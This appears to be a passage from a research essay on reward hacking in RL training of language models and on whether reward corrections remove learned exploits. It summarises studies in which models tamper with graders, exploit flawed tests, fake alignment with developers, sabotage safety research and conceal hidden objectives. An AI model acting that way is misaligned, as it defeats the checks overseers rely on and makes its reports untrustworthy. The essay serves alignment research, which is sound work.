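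The opposing view is that rewarding bad behavior even briefly may teach a policy a general tendency, such as deceiving whoever checks its work, and that later correction may only hide it. When labelers start rating the visible behavior lower, the policy can avoid the penalty by losing the tendency or by showing it only where nobody penalizes it. Labelers would see the same improvement in both cases. This worry was part of the dispute over whether labeling can keep pace with changes in a policy, since a late label may not undo what an early mistake taught.

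Exploiting the reward can waste training. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), two small language models learned to tamper with the program that graded their code. They did so in 99.9% and 78.9% of attempts, and by the end they could solve only 1.2% and 1.9% of a set of coding problems without tampering. This kind of exploitation is easy to notice, and no developer would release such a model.

### Why correction leaves a remainder

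Suppose that a policy uses an exploit with probability p and otherwise answers honestly. The exploit earns a reward of r(exploit) and the honest answer r(honest). If p = σ(z), where z is a number that training adjusts, then the average reward changes with z at the rate

p(1 − p)(r(exploit) − r(honest))

Suppose that after a correction, the exploit earns one point less than the honest answer. Training then pushes z down with a force of 0.25 when half the outputs contain the exploit, about 0.03 when 3% do, and about 0.001 when 0.1% do. The force weakens because training has fewer chances to penalize the exploit as the policy produces it less often. The policy may therefore keep using the exploit more often than it did originally.

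### Correcting the reward in the middle of a run

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, ran an experiment close to online correction. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on programming problems and rewarded it for the share of tests it passed. The test program had three loopholes, one of which accepted an object that counts as equal to any expected answer. Nobody told the model about the loopholes, but after about 164 training steps, at least a quarter of its solutions passed the flawed tests while failing nearly all of a complete set of tests.

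At step 180, when 40% of solutions were exploits, the researchers copied the model and trained one copy with the complete tests as its reward. This was like an ideal refit, since the new reward closed every known loophole. The share of exploits fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, and honest solutions recovered.

The model's knowledge of the loopholes hardly changed. At intervals, the researchers showed it a fixed set of exploits and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether the tests would accept it, and how. The model answered all three questions well for about 74% of the exploits before the switch and about 73% afterward. When the researchers brought back the flawed tests after 80 steps, exploits again made up a quarter of solutions within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

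This is good evidence that correcting the reward doesn't return a policy to its earlier state, but weaker evidence of a hidden tendency to misbehave. A model that understands a loophole can also avoid it, and Beigi and colleagues note that the same knowledge can help a model satisfy both the tests and the task. The leftover 3% may also explain much of the exploit's faster return. In the simple model above, an exploit grows from 3% to 25% of outputs about 7.5 times as fast as it grows from 0.4% to 25%, even if the policy has no hidden knowledge.

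Partial corrections were much less effective. In other copies of the model, the researchers closed two loopholes and left one open. After 60 steps, exploits of the open loophole made up between 49% and 61% of solutions, depending on the loophole. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) similarly reports that penalizing only the exploits a detector catches produces policies that mostly use exploits it misses. Refitting a reward model on the exploits that labelers have noticed could have the same effect.

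The model's ability to explain the loopholes rose about 40 steps before exploits became common. During that time, online labelers who judge only outputs would have had little to correct, however quickly their labels arrived.

### Whether exploitation spreads to other behavior

Any effects of exploitation that remain after correction are a limited problem if the policy only retains one loophole, but they are more worrying if exploitation in one task changes how the policy behaves in others.

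In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious exploits, starting with flattery. Some models occasionally went on to tamper with the code that computed their reward. Retraining them not to exploit the early tasks made tampering less common but did not eliminate it.

*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor et al., 2025) used a simpler method, fine-tuning models on demonstrations of reward hacking (exploiting a flawed reward) in harmless tasks. The models then exploited new tasks, and some also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, a wider change called emergent misalignment. The study shows that written examples can teach these behaviors, but not how often reinforcement learning would.

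In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers told a model about several coding exploits, either by training it on synthetic documents or by describing the exploits in its prompt. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. In unrelated tests, models that had learned to exploit these tasks pretended to share their developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research.

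At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the work with openly available models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The models usually learned to exploit the tasks, but wider misalignment was inconsistent. Among the runs that used only synthetic documents, the most misaligned averaged 12.8% across six tests. Most of that came from one test, in which the model invented evidence against a colleague 65% of the time. In the runs that relied on prompts, the largest model showed hardly any increase in misalignment.

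A later replication found a clearer effect. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, using prompts that hinted at the exploits. Misalignment rose as the model learned to exploit the tests, but not in runs where it never learned to do so. Closing the loopholes also kept misalignment low. Together, these studies make it likely that learning to exploit tests can affect other behavior, but the extent depends heavily on the model and the training.

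Whether training on some exploits makes a model more likely to use others varies by model family. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, GPT-OSS models trained on some exploits used unfamiliar ones more often, whether or not they were asked to. Qwen models did so only when explicitly asked.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* offers some evidence about why a narrow lesson might spread. It reports that models can learn to be harmful only on the narrow task they train on, but that becoming harmful in general is a more stable and efficient solution. If the same is true of exploitation, training may strengthen a general tendency even though the reward favored only one exploit.

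### What later training repairs

Anthropic also tried ordinary RLHF, with chat-like prompts, on the models that had learned to exploit its coding tasks. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), this reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the effect remained on some agentic tests, in which the model carries out a task instead of just answering. As the lasting-effects view predicts, the correction worked much less well outside the kind of situation it covered.

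Dubiński and colleagues looked for a similar effect that remained after later training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which makes it misaligned on many other subjects, and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. After that, it gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the prompt asked for answers formatted as computer code, the rate was about ten times as high, but still only 0.41%.

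That small remainder supports the wasted-training view more than the paper's emphasis suggests. The result was much worse when the insecure code stayed in the data. With one fifth insecure code and the rest harmless chat, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions but to 22.3% of questions in the coding format. A reward model that scores most requests correctly but still rewards an exploit on one rare kind of request might have a similar effect.

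In other results, repair appears easy. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that fine-tuning on a small number of correct answers suppressed emergent misalignment, even when the answers came from a different subject. The paper makes this claim only about emergent misalignment. In *MONA* (2025), a policy in a toy environment initially exploited its reward every time. Under corrected incentives, it stopped doing so and learned the desired behavior in about as many steps as a policy starting from scratch.

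However, the evidence for quick repair may be weaker than it looks. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained models alternately on misaligned and aligned data. Much of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared once they controlled for differences in response length. They found that misalignment also depended on superficial features of the data, so their results weaken the evidence for both views.

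The content of a correction matters too. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) trained a model on 605 demonstrations of reward hacking from *School of Reward Hacks*. Removing 151 of them before training did not change the model's score for exploiting new tasks, but replacing those 151 with good-faith answers lowered it by 21 points on a 100-point scale. The experiment changed a new model's training data rather than repairing a trained model, but it suggests that labelers should compare an exploit with a good answer to the same request instead of filtering it out.

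#### Changing what the exploit means

Anthropic found that three measures helped: preventing the exploitation, making the RLHF safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that exploiting the reward is acceptable in this case. The model still learns the exploit, but as permitted behavior. Dubiński and colleagues report that inoculation prompting reduced misalignment by 75% to 90% and that Anthropic had started using it to train Claude models.

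Jose and Stastny confirmed that inoculation prompting worked in their setting, but noted that Golechha and colleagues had found no measurable benefit. They also tried to get the same result without changing the prompts, by training the model before reinforcement learning on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged. Yet after learning to exploit the tests, it was more misaligned than the model that had never seen the documents. Its scores in individual runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, while the other model's ranged from 0.25 to 0.36. Asking a corrected policy about its attitudes is therefore a poor way to find out what exploitation taught it.

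### From test programs to learned reward models

Most of this evidence comes from coding tasks with flawed tests or from deliberate training on bad examples. A policy may learn different behaviors from a reward model that slowly becomes unreliable as the policy changes.

An exploit that makes a program quit before its tests can run is plainly cheating, and a language model has probably read many texts that connect cheating with other bad conduct. Anthropic's researchers proposed that this association spreads the misalignment, which would explain why calling the exploit acceptable prevents the spread. If they are right, a bonus for long answers should do little lasting damage, because people don't generally regard long answers as misconduct. Invented clause numbers and false claims of a successful booking are closer to deception, so they may carry more risk. This ranking is an inference, since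 none of these experiments compared such exploits under a learned reward model.

The experiments also made exploitation unusually easy to learn. In Anthropic's experiments and both replications, the models received information about the exploits in advance, and by the end of training Jose and Stastny's exploiting models used the exploits almost every time. An error in a learned reward model usually adds only a fraction of a point to the reward for some answers, and the policy has to find it by chance.

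Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a model more closely related to RLHF, because it exploits the systematic biases of reward models and conceals this. But its developers trained it to do so, to let other researchers practice detecting hidden objectives. It therefore shows that a policy can have such an objective, but not that RLHF with an imperfect reward model produces one.

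Reward models may themselves generalize too broadly from a narrow mistake. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), reward models trained on 1,000 pairs with harmful preferences in a narrow area also came to favor harmful answers to general questions. Language models trained on the same pairs changed much less. A reward model trained on a batch of bad labels could therefore reward many kinds of bad behavior, which is a reason to check labels before they affect a policy's training.

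### Continuing the policy or starting again

A hypothetical run shows how the timing of correction changes what a policy learns. The run produces 150,000 answers in 20 equal stretches. An exploit appears in 0.1% of answers in the first stretch, and without correction that share doubles in each later stretch until every answer contains it. Suppose that with online labeling, a refit removes the reward for the exploit after the sixth stretch, while with batch refresh, the refit comes after the run.

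| | Online labeling | Batch refresh, policy continued | Batch refresh, policy restarted |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the policy first trains on the corrected reward | During the run | At the start of the next run | From its first step |
| Rewarded uses of the exploit before that | About 470 | About 83,000 | None |
| What has to remove the habit | Further training | Further training | Nothing, as the new policy never learned it |

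Online labeling does far better than continuing to train a policy after a full run with a frozen reward model. But restarting the policy avoids the question of whether correction removes a habit or hides it, because developers discard the weights that learned the habit and keep only the labels. The batch practice of Stiennon and colleagues and Bai and colleagues may therefore be safer in this respect than the original 2017 proposal. Rolling back to an approved checkpoint would have the same advantage.

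This is an inference from how the methods work. The results of *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* also favor restarting, but the experiment measured only quality, not lasting tendencies. A direct test would train policies under all three arrangements with the same number of labels until they were equally good. It would then compare how quickly each relearned an old exploit when the old reward returned, and how each behaved on unrelated tasks.

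Restarting has limits even if the inference is right. The starting model has to be free of learned exploits, which it may not be if developers train it on high-scoring answers from the policy they meant to discard. The new policy can also find new exploits, as happened when Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model and started again. They prefer penalties that take effect during the run, partly because restarting is expensive.

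A repaired reward may also fail to train a new policy well, as McKinney and colleagues found for rewards learned online. But when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on their repaired rewards, the policies were nearly optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In glucose monitoring, however, performance got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair.

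Developers could train a new policy on the corrected reward model and continue labeling its outputs while it trains. One reason to continue labeling is that new policies found loopholes in frozen Atari reward models.
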